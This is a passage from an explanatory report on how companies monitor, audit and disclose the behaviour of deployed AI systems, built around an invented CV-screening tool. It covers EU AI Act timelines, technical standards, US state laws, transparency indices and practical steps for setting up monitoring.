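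METR publishes criticism, which counts against the suspicion that it merely approves what its host writes. But it also accepted the company's overall conclusion in all three 2026 reviews described here, and outsiders cannot tell how much its closeness to the company contributed to that. The point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors do not need the bank's permission to stay.

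Anthropic used one of its Claude models to check whether a draft of the August report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, took 24 minutes, and opened its review by disclosing its conflict of interest. Such a check may catch errors quickly, but it does not make the audit more independent.

Kim and colleagues suggest publishing assurance reports at regular intervals, so that a company's reputation suffers if it ignores them. Publication would also expose auditors who never find anything. The company would still choose its own auditor unless a regulator or another third party appointed one.

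Competence is a separate problem. Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with Local Law 144 and found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Kim and colleagues note that training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage. The audit of the CV tool needs someone who can query logs, someone who understands sampling and someone who knows recruitment, and few people combine all three. Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face made a related point about METR's new access, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports: the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

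Even a competent and independent auditor can examine only the records she can access. Groves and colleagues found that auditors in New York struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Diakopoulos adds that an auditor may need access to several companies. In the invented case, the employer can give the auditor access to its own database and, if its contract with the vendor allows, to the vendor's log. The supplier of the language model has no contract with the employer and may refuse access. If it does, the auditor should report that she could not test whether the supplier changed its model in October, and limit her conclusion to the records she saw.

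## What laws and standards require, and from when

The auditor in the invented case checked the employer against its own monitoring plan and statement to applicants. In February 2027 she could not have held it to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because those rules did not yet apply to hiring tools.

Many of the documents compliance teams read about monitoring are not yet binding. A draft standard can still change, companies are free to depart from official guidance, and an expected publication date may change. A company therefore needs to know who must follow each rule, how binding it is and when it takes effect.

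### The new European dates

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start of the Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Providers of high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

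The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing compliance were all late, which made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers had expected.

Other parts of the Act already apply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, the chapter on penalties since August 2025 and most of the remaining rules since 2 August 2026. An authority can therefore use the Act against a banned system, but not yet against a vendor that sells a hiring tool without a monitoring plan. Data protection and equality law cover the hiring tool in the meantime.

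When the high-risk rules begin in December 2027, Article 111 of the Act will exempt hiring tools that are already on the market, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Hiring tools often change. The invented vendor has to replace its language model by March 2027 because the supplier is withdrawing the old one, and another replacement a year later could end the tool's exemption. The vendor's change records would then be the main evidence of whether the exemption still applies.

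### Whom the AI Act binds, and what a breach can cost

The Act applies to providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based, so a vendor in Boston with a customer in Madrid has the same duties as a Spanish vendor. It also applies to deployers, such as the employer.

A provider can argue that its system is not high-risk, even though Annex III lists the use, if the system poses no significant risk to people. The provider must document its reasons before the first sale, and authorities can ask to see them. The CV vendor could hardly use this exception, because the Act always treats an Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk.

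Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching most duties of providers and deployers. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so the invented vendor would risk a fine of at most €120,000 if its turnover were €4 million. A company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information faces a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which could apply if it alters a monitoring record before handing it over.

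Article 99 sets fines for breaching the duty to run a quality management system, meaning the procedures a provider uses to keep its products compliant. Article 17 makes post-market monitoring part of that system, so a provider that neglects its monitoring plan can be fined for a defective quality system, even though Article 99 does not name post-market monitoring.

The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality-system duty in a simplified way, which the Act originally offered only to the very smallest. A small vendor can therefore keep its written procedures short, but it should not assume it can skip monitoring or logging, because the simplification in the Act's original wording did not exempt anyone from either.

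National authorities will supervise the CV vendor, because another company makes the language model inside its tool. If the model's maker sold its own hiring tool, the European Commission's AI Office would generally supervise that tool. Different authorities could therefore supervise two competing hiring tools, and may expect different things of a monitoring plan. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's larger role among the eight changes that companies should deal with first.

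### From a binding template to guidance

The original Act required the Commission to issue a template for monitoring plans and a list of what each plan must contain by 2 February 2026, through an implementing act (a legally binding EU rule). The amended Article 72, as it appears in the AI Act Service Desk's text, instead requires the Commission to adopt guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

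According to a summary on the Austrian Parliament's website, the Omnibus proposal presents this change as more flexibility for companies. Providers must still write a plan and follow it, but they will have more freedom over its layout and contents.

The template may not be voluntary for every provider. Article 72 calls it guidance but also tells makers of regulated products to use "the template" if they add their AI monitoring to an existing plan. An authority might read this as an obligation for a maker of medical devices, although a vendor of hiring tools could ignore it. The vendor would still be wise to note where its plan departs from the template and why, because an inspector will probably consult the template.

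Timing will be a bigger problem for new products. The plan has to exist before the first sale, so a vendor that launches a hiring tool in December 2027 may have only three months to compare its plan with the guidance.

### What a harmonised standard does

The AI Act states most of its requirements, including the one on logs, in general terms. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn such requirements into voluntary technical specifications, known as harmonised standards.

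Companies still have a strong reason to follow harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, it shifts the burden of proof to any authority that thinks the system breaks the law. A provider that chooses its own method has to justify that method itself.

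A published standard creates the presumption only after the Commission has checked that its text matches the Act and decided to cite it. Each cited standard has an annex that links its clauses to articles of the Act. An auditor should read this annex first, because the presumption covers only the articles listed there.

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research. A draft standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a formal vote. In October 2025, the bodies took the unusual step of letting AI standards skip the vote if the enquiry goes well, to save time, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*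 (2025) describes.

The drawback is that comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version of the standard, so a company could build its logs to the first version and have to change them when the second appears. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also asked the Commission to improve the transparency of the standards bodies' work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

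### Which standards are ready

Three standards matter most for monitoring records, and by late October 2026 the Commission had cited only one of them.

| Standard | Subject | Stage | Cited in the Official Journal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management systems for providers | Adopted on 12 July 2026 | Yes, on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, written for the AI Act | Draft of May 2026, sent out for enquiry | No |
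| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, international | Final draft | No |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, which lists the citation as Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Articles that date the standard to July are usually referring to its adoption, and those that date it to October to its legal effect.

EN 18286 applies to providers in every sector and describes how to set up and maintain a quality management system. The Commission's request for it included post-market monitoring processes, so a vendor that follows it should find it easier to defend how it organises its monitoring. But logging, accuracy and human oversight are separate items in the request, and the standards for those are not finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything". The CV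 vendor could meet EN 18286 and still have to prove by other means that its log records the right events.

Both logging standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and a European one, are still drafts. In early June, Smith's *AI regulation, standards and reality* (2026) reported that the international standard had just reached the final draft stage and the European one the enquiry stage. The July list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still shows both as under development. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also labels ISO/IEC 24970 a final draft, and the German standards institute DIN lists it as a final draft for adoption in Europe.

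The progress of EN 18286 gives a rough forecast for the European logging standard. The enquiry on EN 18286 was due to open within weeks of late October 2025, and the Commission cited the standard about 11 months later. At the same pace, the logging standard would be cited in the Official Journal around May 2027, seven months before it is needed for hiring tools. This extrapolates from a single case, and the programme has missed its dates before. A vendor should build its log now from the drafts and leave room for extra fields.

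### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

No EU law requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but customers often ask vendors for one. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply for certification, whatever its size, including both the CV vendor and the employer.

The standard's main text requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, by what methods, when to measure and when to evaluate the results. The organisation must keep documents as evidence, carry out internal audits and have its management review the system at planned intervals. The standard does not specify a measure or set a threshold. A plan that checks only whether the CV tool is online could satisfy the wording, although a good certifier would ask how that check relates to the risks the vendor has identified.

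Two of the controls listed in an annex directly concern monitoring records. One requires the organisation to define and document what it needs to keep the AI system running, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The other requires it to decide at which stages of the system's life to record event logs, and to record them at least while the system is in use. Neither specifies the fields of a log entry or how long to keep one.

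An organisation can also leave out a control if it gives its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability, so a customer should ask for this document along with the certificate. If the CV vendor excluded the control on event logs, for example because its customers host the tool, the employer needs to know that before a rejected applicant complains.

European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and SIST published the Slovenian edition, *Information technology* (2026), in May 2026. The "EN" in its new name marks it as a European standard but does not make it a harmonised one under the AI Act. The European Commission says that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires, which is why it asked for EN 18286. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives a vendor useful groundwork for the Act, but it does not give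 a presumption of conformity.

### The American rules

The best-known US state laws on AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, apply mainly to a few large frontier developers. These companies train the models that need the most computing power and, in California and New York, have annual revenue above $500 million. Some of California's duties, such as reporting incidents, also apply to smaller frontier developers. In the CV case, none of the three laws binds the employer, or the vendor unless it trains such models itself, but they may well bind the supplier of the language model.

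| Law | In force | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; faster incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Independent audit every year, beginning in 2028 |

California's law has each developer write its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer does not follow it. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law may encourage developers to promise little. New York also allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an outside check every year.

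In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply with these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

Lesser-known rules matter more to an ordinary employer. California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep the data from such systems for at least four years. The hypothetical employer's practice of deleting CVs after 12 months would be a problem if it hired in California, even though SB 53 would not apply to it. Employers in New York City have to comply with the bias audit requirements of Local Law 144.

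In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for the "high-impact" AI they use. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The safeguards include testing before use, monitoring afterwards for performance and harm, and human oversight. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The rules would probably apply to an agency that screened job applicants with the CV tool, and the vendor could then expect the agency to request monitoring data as a condition of the sale.

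The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations monitor how a system behaves in production and carry out a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals, overrides, incident response, changes to the system and its retirement. The CV vendor could use that list to outline its plan. The framework contains no formulas or limits, and organisations cannot be certified against it as they can against ISO/IEC 42001.

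### Banks and medical devices

Banks were monitoring models long before the current rules on AI. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, to have people who did not build a model challenge it, and to monitor each model for as long as it was in use. Monitoring included comparing forecasts with outcomes and analysing how often staff overrode the model.

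Such guidance is not a regulation, so a bank does not break the law merely by departing from it. Examiners can still criticise a bank whose weak controls make it unsafe, so the guidance carries more weight in practice than a voluntary framework. Supervisors can replace guidance without a vote in Congress, so a bank should record which edition it followed. It should also record whether that edition covers the kind of AI it uses, because guidance written for statistical credit models may be poorly suited to a chatbot.

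In the United States, makers of medical devices must by law report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Since 2 February 2026, the agency's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires makers to collect and use feedback after a device is on sale. The FDA can also order a surveillance study for some higher-risk devices.

None of this creates a general US duty to measure drift in medical AI. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how companies should measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it had not settled the question. However, a maker that has promised such monitoring in an authorised change plan must carry it out.

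Great Britain has stricter wording on surveillance. Regulations in force since 16 June 2025 require makers of medical devices to run a surveillance system for each device, based on a written plan, to report serious incidents, and to produce regular reviews. The regulations apply to software only if it counts as a medical device, which depends on its intended purpose. A program that detects tumours counts, but one that only types up a doctor's dictation may not, even though an error in either could harm a patient.

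### The timeline to 2028

| Date | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | New surveillance rules for medical devices in Great Britain | Law in force |
| 1 October 2025 | Four-year record rule for automated hiring decisions in California | Law in force |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Law in force |
| 2 February 2026 | New FDA quality regulation for device makers | Law in force |
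| April 2026 | Safeguards due for high-impact AI in US federal agencies | Binding on agencies, with waivers |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus amends the AI Act | Law in force |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 cited in the Official Journal | Voluntary standard with legal effect |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's SB 315 also starts around this date | Law with a future date |
| About May 2027 | European logging standard cited | Forecast |
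| 2 September 2027 | Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans due | Future guidance; only the deadline binds the Commission |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for hiring, credit scoring and other Annex III uses | Law with a future date |
| 2028 | First yearly audits of large frontier developers in Illinois | Law with a future date |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Law with a future date |

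### Relief from a burden, or loss of a common measure

The main argument for the European delay is that it avoids wasted work. Without standards, the CV vendor would have had to guess in August 2026 what an adequate log looks like, pay lawyers to defend the guess, and perhaps rebuild the log a year later. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. The argument for the softer template is similar. A single binding form would have to cover insulin pumps, credit scores and hiring tools, so companies would probably fill in boxes that were irrelevant to their product.

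The high-risk duties will apply to hiring tools 16 months later than planned, which leaves applicants without their protection for longer. In that time, the invented employer alone would process 320,000 applications. Companies that prepared for the original date also gain no advantage over competitors that waited. The delay is useful only if the missing standards are published before it ends. If the logging standard isn't ready by December 2027, vendors will still have to guess how to comply.

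The lack of a common measure is a more lasting problem, as figures from the CV tool show. In October, 7% of the sampled applicants whom the tool did not recommend met every requirement. Suppose that 2% of the recommended applicants failed to meet one. The vendor could then report any of three figures for the same month:

- 7% of the applicants it did not recommend were qualified
- 5% of all its recommendations were wrong
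- 12% of all qualified applicants were passed over

All three are correct. A vendor that reports 5% looks more than twice as good as a competitor with an identical tool that reports 12%. An employer choosing between them, or an authority looking for the worst tools on the market, would have to recalculate the percentages from the raw counts, if the vendors kept them.

A binding template that only required a heading called "accuracy" would not have solved this, because all three figures could have gone under it. It matters more whether the guidance of September 2027 defines a few measures for each kind of use, with formulas and the counts behind them. Most vendors would probably adopt such definitions voluntarily, because customers and inspectors would ask for them.

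## What AI companies disclose and what their customers ask for

Until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, a company's monitoring records depend largely on its own choices and on what its customers, insurers and investors demand. Researchers can usually see only what a company publishes, so their studies are a better measure of disclosure than of monitoring.

### What model developers publish

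The CV tool runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many other products also use. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how well 13 developers of such models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, publicly document their models' effects after release. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), they assessed four practices, which they divided into 19 supporting processes.

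The examples in the table come from *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025), the report that introduced the four practices.

| Practice | Example of a process | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Publish statistics by country, sector or use | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Report effects on jobs and the environment | Moderate | Moderate |
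| Report incidents and policy violations | Publish summaries of what monitoring found | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Explain what happens after a complaint | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings for the rest of the field because Partnership on AI's web page shows the results twice, and the two versions disagree. "Limited" better fits Partnership on AI's general finding that the rest of the field often lags, but that finding is not enough to confirm which rating is correct.

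The ratings measure progress between 2025 and 2026, and the starting point was low. In 2025, Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that developers shared summaries of their monitoring findings or, with Anthropic as an early exception, usage data. A developer could therefore make "significant" progress and still publish too little for a customer to rely on. Partnership on AI is also not a complete outsider, since five of the 13 companies (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Meta, then Facebook) helped found it in 2016.

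### Why nobody knows how common the harms are

Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers do report child sexual abuse material. Anthropic, for example, reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between July and December 2025. An outsider could not turn that count into a rate without knowing how much content the company checked and how much its detection missed. Better detection could raise the count even if users uploaded less of the material.

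Anthropic also publishes reports on other kinds of misuse, which describe real cases, how the company detected them and what it did. These case reports show that a kind of misuse happens but not how often. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic also gives some totals, such as the number of accounts it has banned.

Part of the difficulty is that no single company has all the data, as in the CV case. Pratt and Tanjaya add that privacy rules, contracts and competition discourage companies from combining what they know, and that without agreed responsibilities, each company can say another is responsible. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, may never see how people use them.

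Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented AI incidents are increasing. The counts alone don't show whether AI is causing more harm, more people are using it, or more people are reporting what goes wrong.

### A transparency score that fell from 58 to 41

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Nine of the 13 developers also appear in Partnership on AI's review.

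Seven of the indicators concern monitoring after release. They ask whether the developer:

- rewards outsiders who find flaws in the model, through a public "bug bounty"
- explains how outsiders can report flaws
- states its policy on legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith
- discloses major security incidents
- discloses incidents of misuse
- coordinates with government bodies after release
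- lets users give feedback and summarises what they said

The CV vendor could use this information to report a flaw in the supplier's model, but would not learn how often the model fails, because a developer can earn all seven points without publishing an error rate.

The 2025 index was a harder test, so the fall in the average doesn't by itself show a collapse in openness. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some requirements stricter. A developer could once earn a point by describing a language model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

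The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new, and their scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) average 21.5. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The 2024 average also included five companies that the 2025 index left out.

Fewer developers helped with the scoring, too. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports about themselves, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. That year, the researchers compiled reports on six other companies from public sources. An AI agent that searched alongside them found information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. All 13 companies could then respond to their first scores, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company may therefore have a low score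 partly because it did not respond.

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's total score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while IBM's and Writer's rose despite the stricter criteria. Because only nine indicators stayed the same, nobody can fully separate these changes from the effect of the new criteria. The index is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure was poor in 2025 than that it had become much worse.

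The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's website. It covers models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so a customer should not use it to choose a model today.

### What deployers publish

Companies that use AI publish even less about how they control it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined public information from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors worldwide.

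| What the company publicly reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A way to trace AI's ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |
| An internal channel for employees' complaints about AI | 2.3% |

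The register matters most for monitoring, because a company that does not know which models it uses cannot decide which ones to watch. More than 2.7% of companies may have one, since the researchers counted only explicit public statements and recorded anything unclear as insufficient information. Companies like to advertise a strategy but have little reason to announce an internal list, so the gap between the 43.7% with a strategy and the 2.7% with a register probably exaggerates how many fail to act on their strategies. But the sample favours large companies, and small employers probably do less.

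The study found 447 companies that say they use AI in human resources. Only 7.4% of them, about 33, say they consult their diversity staff on AI projects.

None of these figures measures how many companies monitor AI in use and keep records that somebody could check, and reliable surveys on the question are scarce. Surveys by companies that sell governance software or advice are weak evidence, because respondents usually volunteer and describe their own employer, and the seller benefits from an alarming result. The foundation's report cites research by Thomson Reuters, which sells products to compliance teams. The research links visible AI strategies to revenue growth from AI, but this may be because successful companies have more time to write strategies.

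### Questionnaires, contracts and certificates

When the law doesn't require AI companies to disclose information, the prospect of a sale may be their strongest reason to do so. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 186 reports that developers published at model release and 183 sources of evaluations after release. Universities, nonprofits and other independent groups examined bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously than the developers did. But only developers can say where their training data came from or what work their content moderators do. According to interviews for the study, developers often give such disclosures low priority unless they help customers adopt the product or the law requires them.

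The interviews suggest that customers' questions can have an effect, though they are weaker evidence than a case in which a developer published something because a customer asked. The three top scorers in the Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which also hints at such an effect. However, their lead over other developers is especially large for information on how they build their models, so it is weak evidence about monitoring after release.

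*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) lists procurement, auditing, insurance and due diligence among the ways markets can spread expectations. In procurement, a buyer might send every vendor the same questionnaire and ask to see last month's monitoring record. A vendor that loses a sale because it has no record has a reason to start keeping one, which it can then show to other customers.

Buyers rarely publish the questionnaires they send to vendors, so it is hard to know how often they ask about monitoring. The closest public example is a checklist for recruitment AI that Punzi and colleagues developed with staff at a large bank. It includes detailed questions about monitoring, but it doesn't show that the bank has rejected a vendor over the answers.

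There is also little evidence on contracts. *Covering AI* (Dawson, 2026) reports that some of the 1,000 largest US companies are adding AI governance duties to their service contracts and requiring vendors to insure against risks such as bias and copyright claims. Dawson writes for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if more vendors believed that customers require it.

Customers can also ask for a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that about 13% of companies publicly follow a named AI governance framework, and that 10% of those, or roughly 40 companies in the whole sample, cite ISO/IEC's AI standards. Companies that cite a standard may not hold a certificate or have been asked for one by a customer. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a buyer making an AI certificate a condition of purchase.

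Demand for independent examinations is generally low, according to Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*. The organisation's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* attributes this to unclear rules, little awareness of what assurance offers and companies' fear of exposing their systems. When it asked 76 workshop participants which policies would help most, 46% chose legislation, 41% chose greater transparency (for example, through registers and incident reports) and fewer chose insurance. The poll was small, but it suggests that people interested in assurance trust the law more than the market.

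The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is more hopeful about the market. It argues that companies may adopt assurance voluntarily to win customers' trust and protect their reputations, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. This seems most likely where customers can see a failure, such as the CV tool going offline. An employer may never find out that the tool rejected good applicants.

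### What insurers can price

An insurer could charge a vendor less for keeping good monitoring records, or refuse to pay for a failure that the vendor should have caught. To set the discount, the insurer needs to know how much less often well-monitored systems lead to claims, but nobody has published good figures on how common the failures are. Partnership on AI therefore says insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for assurance and expects the two to develop together.

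Insurance also mainly covers legal liability. If the CV tool wrongly marks down 1,000 applicants and none of them finds out, no one sues and the insurer pays nothing. The premium would then give the vendor little reason to look for that kind of error.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should ask for better risk management instead of excluding AI from their policies. It warns against repeating the 2008 financial crisis, before which some insurers covered mortgage products they could not properly assess. As with certificates, there seems to be no well-documented case of an insurer requiring monitoring records.

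### What investors ask for

Pressure from investors is better documented. Ten investors with $1.2 trillion under management support the project behind the foundation's study. They can nominate up to 100 companies from their portfolios, and they urge companies to take part. The foundation advises investors to look for evidence of how a company approves, monitors, corrects and withdraws its models, rather than for a strategy.

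The share of S&P 500 companies that tell investors AI is a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to a count by The Conference Board and ESGAUGE in DIO Times' *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*. The 72% can include companies that warn AI might damage their reputation but don't monitor it. Companies do have a reason to avoid false claims. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) points to repeated warnings from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and to enforcement and lawsuits over misleading statements about AI.

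In December 2025 the SEC's investor committee asked for companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI and, if material, how AI affects their operations and consumers, according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, replied that the existing rules were enough, and The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) quotes him as wanting to "resist the temptation" of prescriptive requirements.

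Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft, suggests that companies report measures of system performance, incidents and audit results. The recommendations are voluntary and limit reporting to material information, meaning information that could influence a reader's decisions. None of the main international reporting standards the draft reviews has a separate topic for AI.

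In the invented case, the vendor's investors would want to know about a serious fault in the CV tool, because the company's income depends on it. The employer's investors might not care, since the tool hardly affects the employer's profits. The fault could still belong in the employer's sustainability report, which covers effects on people. Investor pressure alone is therefore more likely to improve the vendor's records than the employer's.

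### Reports to regulators, or to everyone

Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to regulators or other companies instead of the public. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of an attack can help other attackers, and a company may tell a regulator things that it would hide from a potential plaintiff. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Partnership on AI says such exchanges help companies detect threats faster but often neglect wider harms to users and society.

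Partnership on AI's disclosure draft lists regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers as the main readers of incident reports. If the reports go only to a regulator, the other three groups can't see them, so they don't help an employer choose between two vendors. Outsiders also can't tell whether the regulator acted. The yearly totals that California and New York plan to publish will not show which developer had the incidents.

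Public reporting can make careful companies look worse than careless ones. Suppose one vendor reports three incidents a year and another reports 30. The second may have a worse product, or it may read every complaint while the first learns of incidents only through lawsuits. A customer who picks the vendor with the lower count could reward poor monitoring. Vendors should therefore publish the count together with the number of applications they processed, their definition of an incident and how they look for incidents.

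Most of the useful facts about an incident can be public even if the full file is not. After the fault in version 4.3, the invented vendor could announce when that version was in use, how far it had marked down test CVs with a long career break, and how many rejections its customer had reopened. These facts would not identify any applicant or help an attacker, and other employers that used version 4.3 would know which of their own rejections to check.

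## How a company can put the practices in place

The invented employer had a monitoring plan, named owners and usable logs before version 4.3 of its CV tool went wrong, so it could find the fault and reopen the affected rejections. A company that starts with none of these should build them first for the one system that could do the most harm.

### Seven steps and their outputs

| Step | Who leads | Output |
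|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Technology leader | List of every AI system in use, with its purpose, supplier, version and users |
| 2. Ranking | Compliance officer | The same list in order of possible harm, with a sentence of reasoning for each system |
| 3. Owners | Both | A name and a deputy for each system, with written authority to stop it |
| 4. First plan | Owner of the riskiest system | One-page monitoring plan |
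| 5. Logging | Technology leader | Complete record of one real decision, from input to outcome |
| 6. Review meeting | Owner | Minutes with decisions, names and deadlines |
| 7. Internal audit | Internal audit | Written findings, with a date for repeating each failed test |

The inventory is hard to complete because department heads may not know about all the AI their staff use. According to Rao and colleagues, some employees use AI through personal accounts even when their company offers an authorised tool. Suppliers also add AI features to software that a company already has. The technology leader should therefore compare department heads' answers with invoices and expense claims.

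The ranking depends on how badly an output could hurt someone, how many people it affects and whether they would notice. Suppose the invented employer also has a chatbot that answers staff questions about holidays. The CV tool comes first because a rejected applicant may never learn that it made a mistake, while an employee who gets a wrong answer from the chatbot will probably complain.

Each system needs an owner before it gets a monitoring plan, because otherwise nobody is responsible for carrying the plan out. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites interviews in which 21 experts described a "responsibility vacuum" around monitoring and maintenance. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. For the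 CV tool, the equivalent would be a recruiter, an analyst and an engineer. One of the three still needs the final say, because otherwise each may wait for the others to act.

AESIA advises providers to choose their indicators before they build the software that collects them, which avoids storing data nobody uses. But if the system is already running, the technology leader should check on the first day that it isn't deleting logs the plan may need.

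The review meeting can be short, but its minutes should include any decision to take no action and the reasons for it. After the first audit, the company can move to the next system on the list, but it should return to the first system from time to time. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) recommends regular "health checks" that examine the monitoring as well as the system.

### Using systems the company already has

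Most companies can start without a new platform. Software teams had largely settled on automated quality checks by about 2008, and similar tools for machine learning followed. Rao and colleagues warn that these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require.

| Existing system | What it can hold | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software operations | Logs, alerts, release records, old versions | Whether the outputs are correct or fair |
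| Quality management | Approved documents, corrective actions, audit findings | Data from daily use |
| Model-risk control, mainly in banks | Inventory, independent challenge, analysis of overrides | Details of models that suppliers run |
| Privacy records | Purposes, suppliers, personal data, retention periods | Quality of outputs; systems without personal data |

A company should keep each kind of record in one place. If engineers track an incident in their ticketing software while compliance keeps a separate file, the two accounts will soon differ. A shared incident number is enough to connect them.

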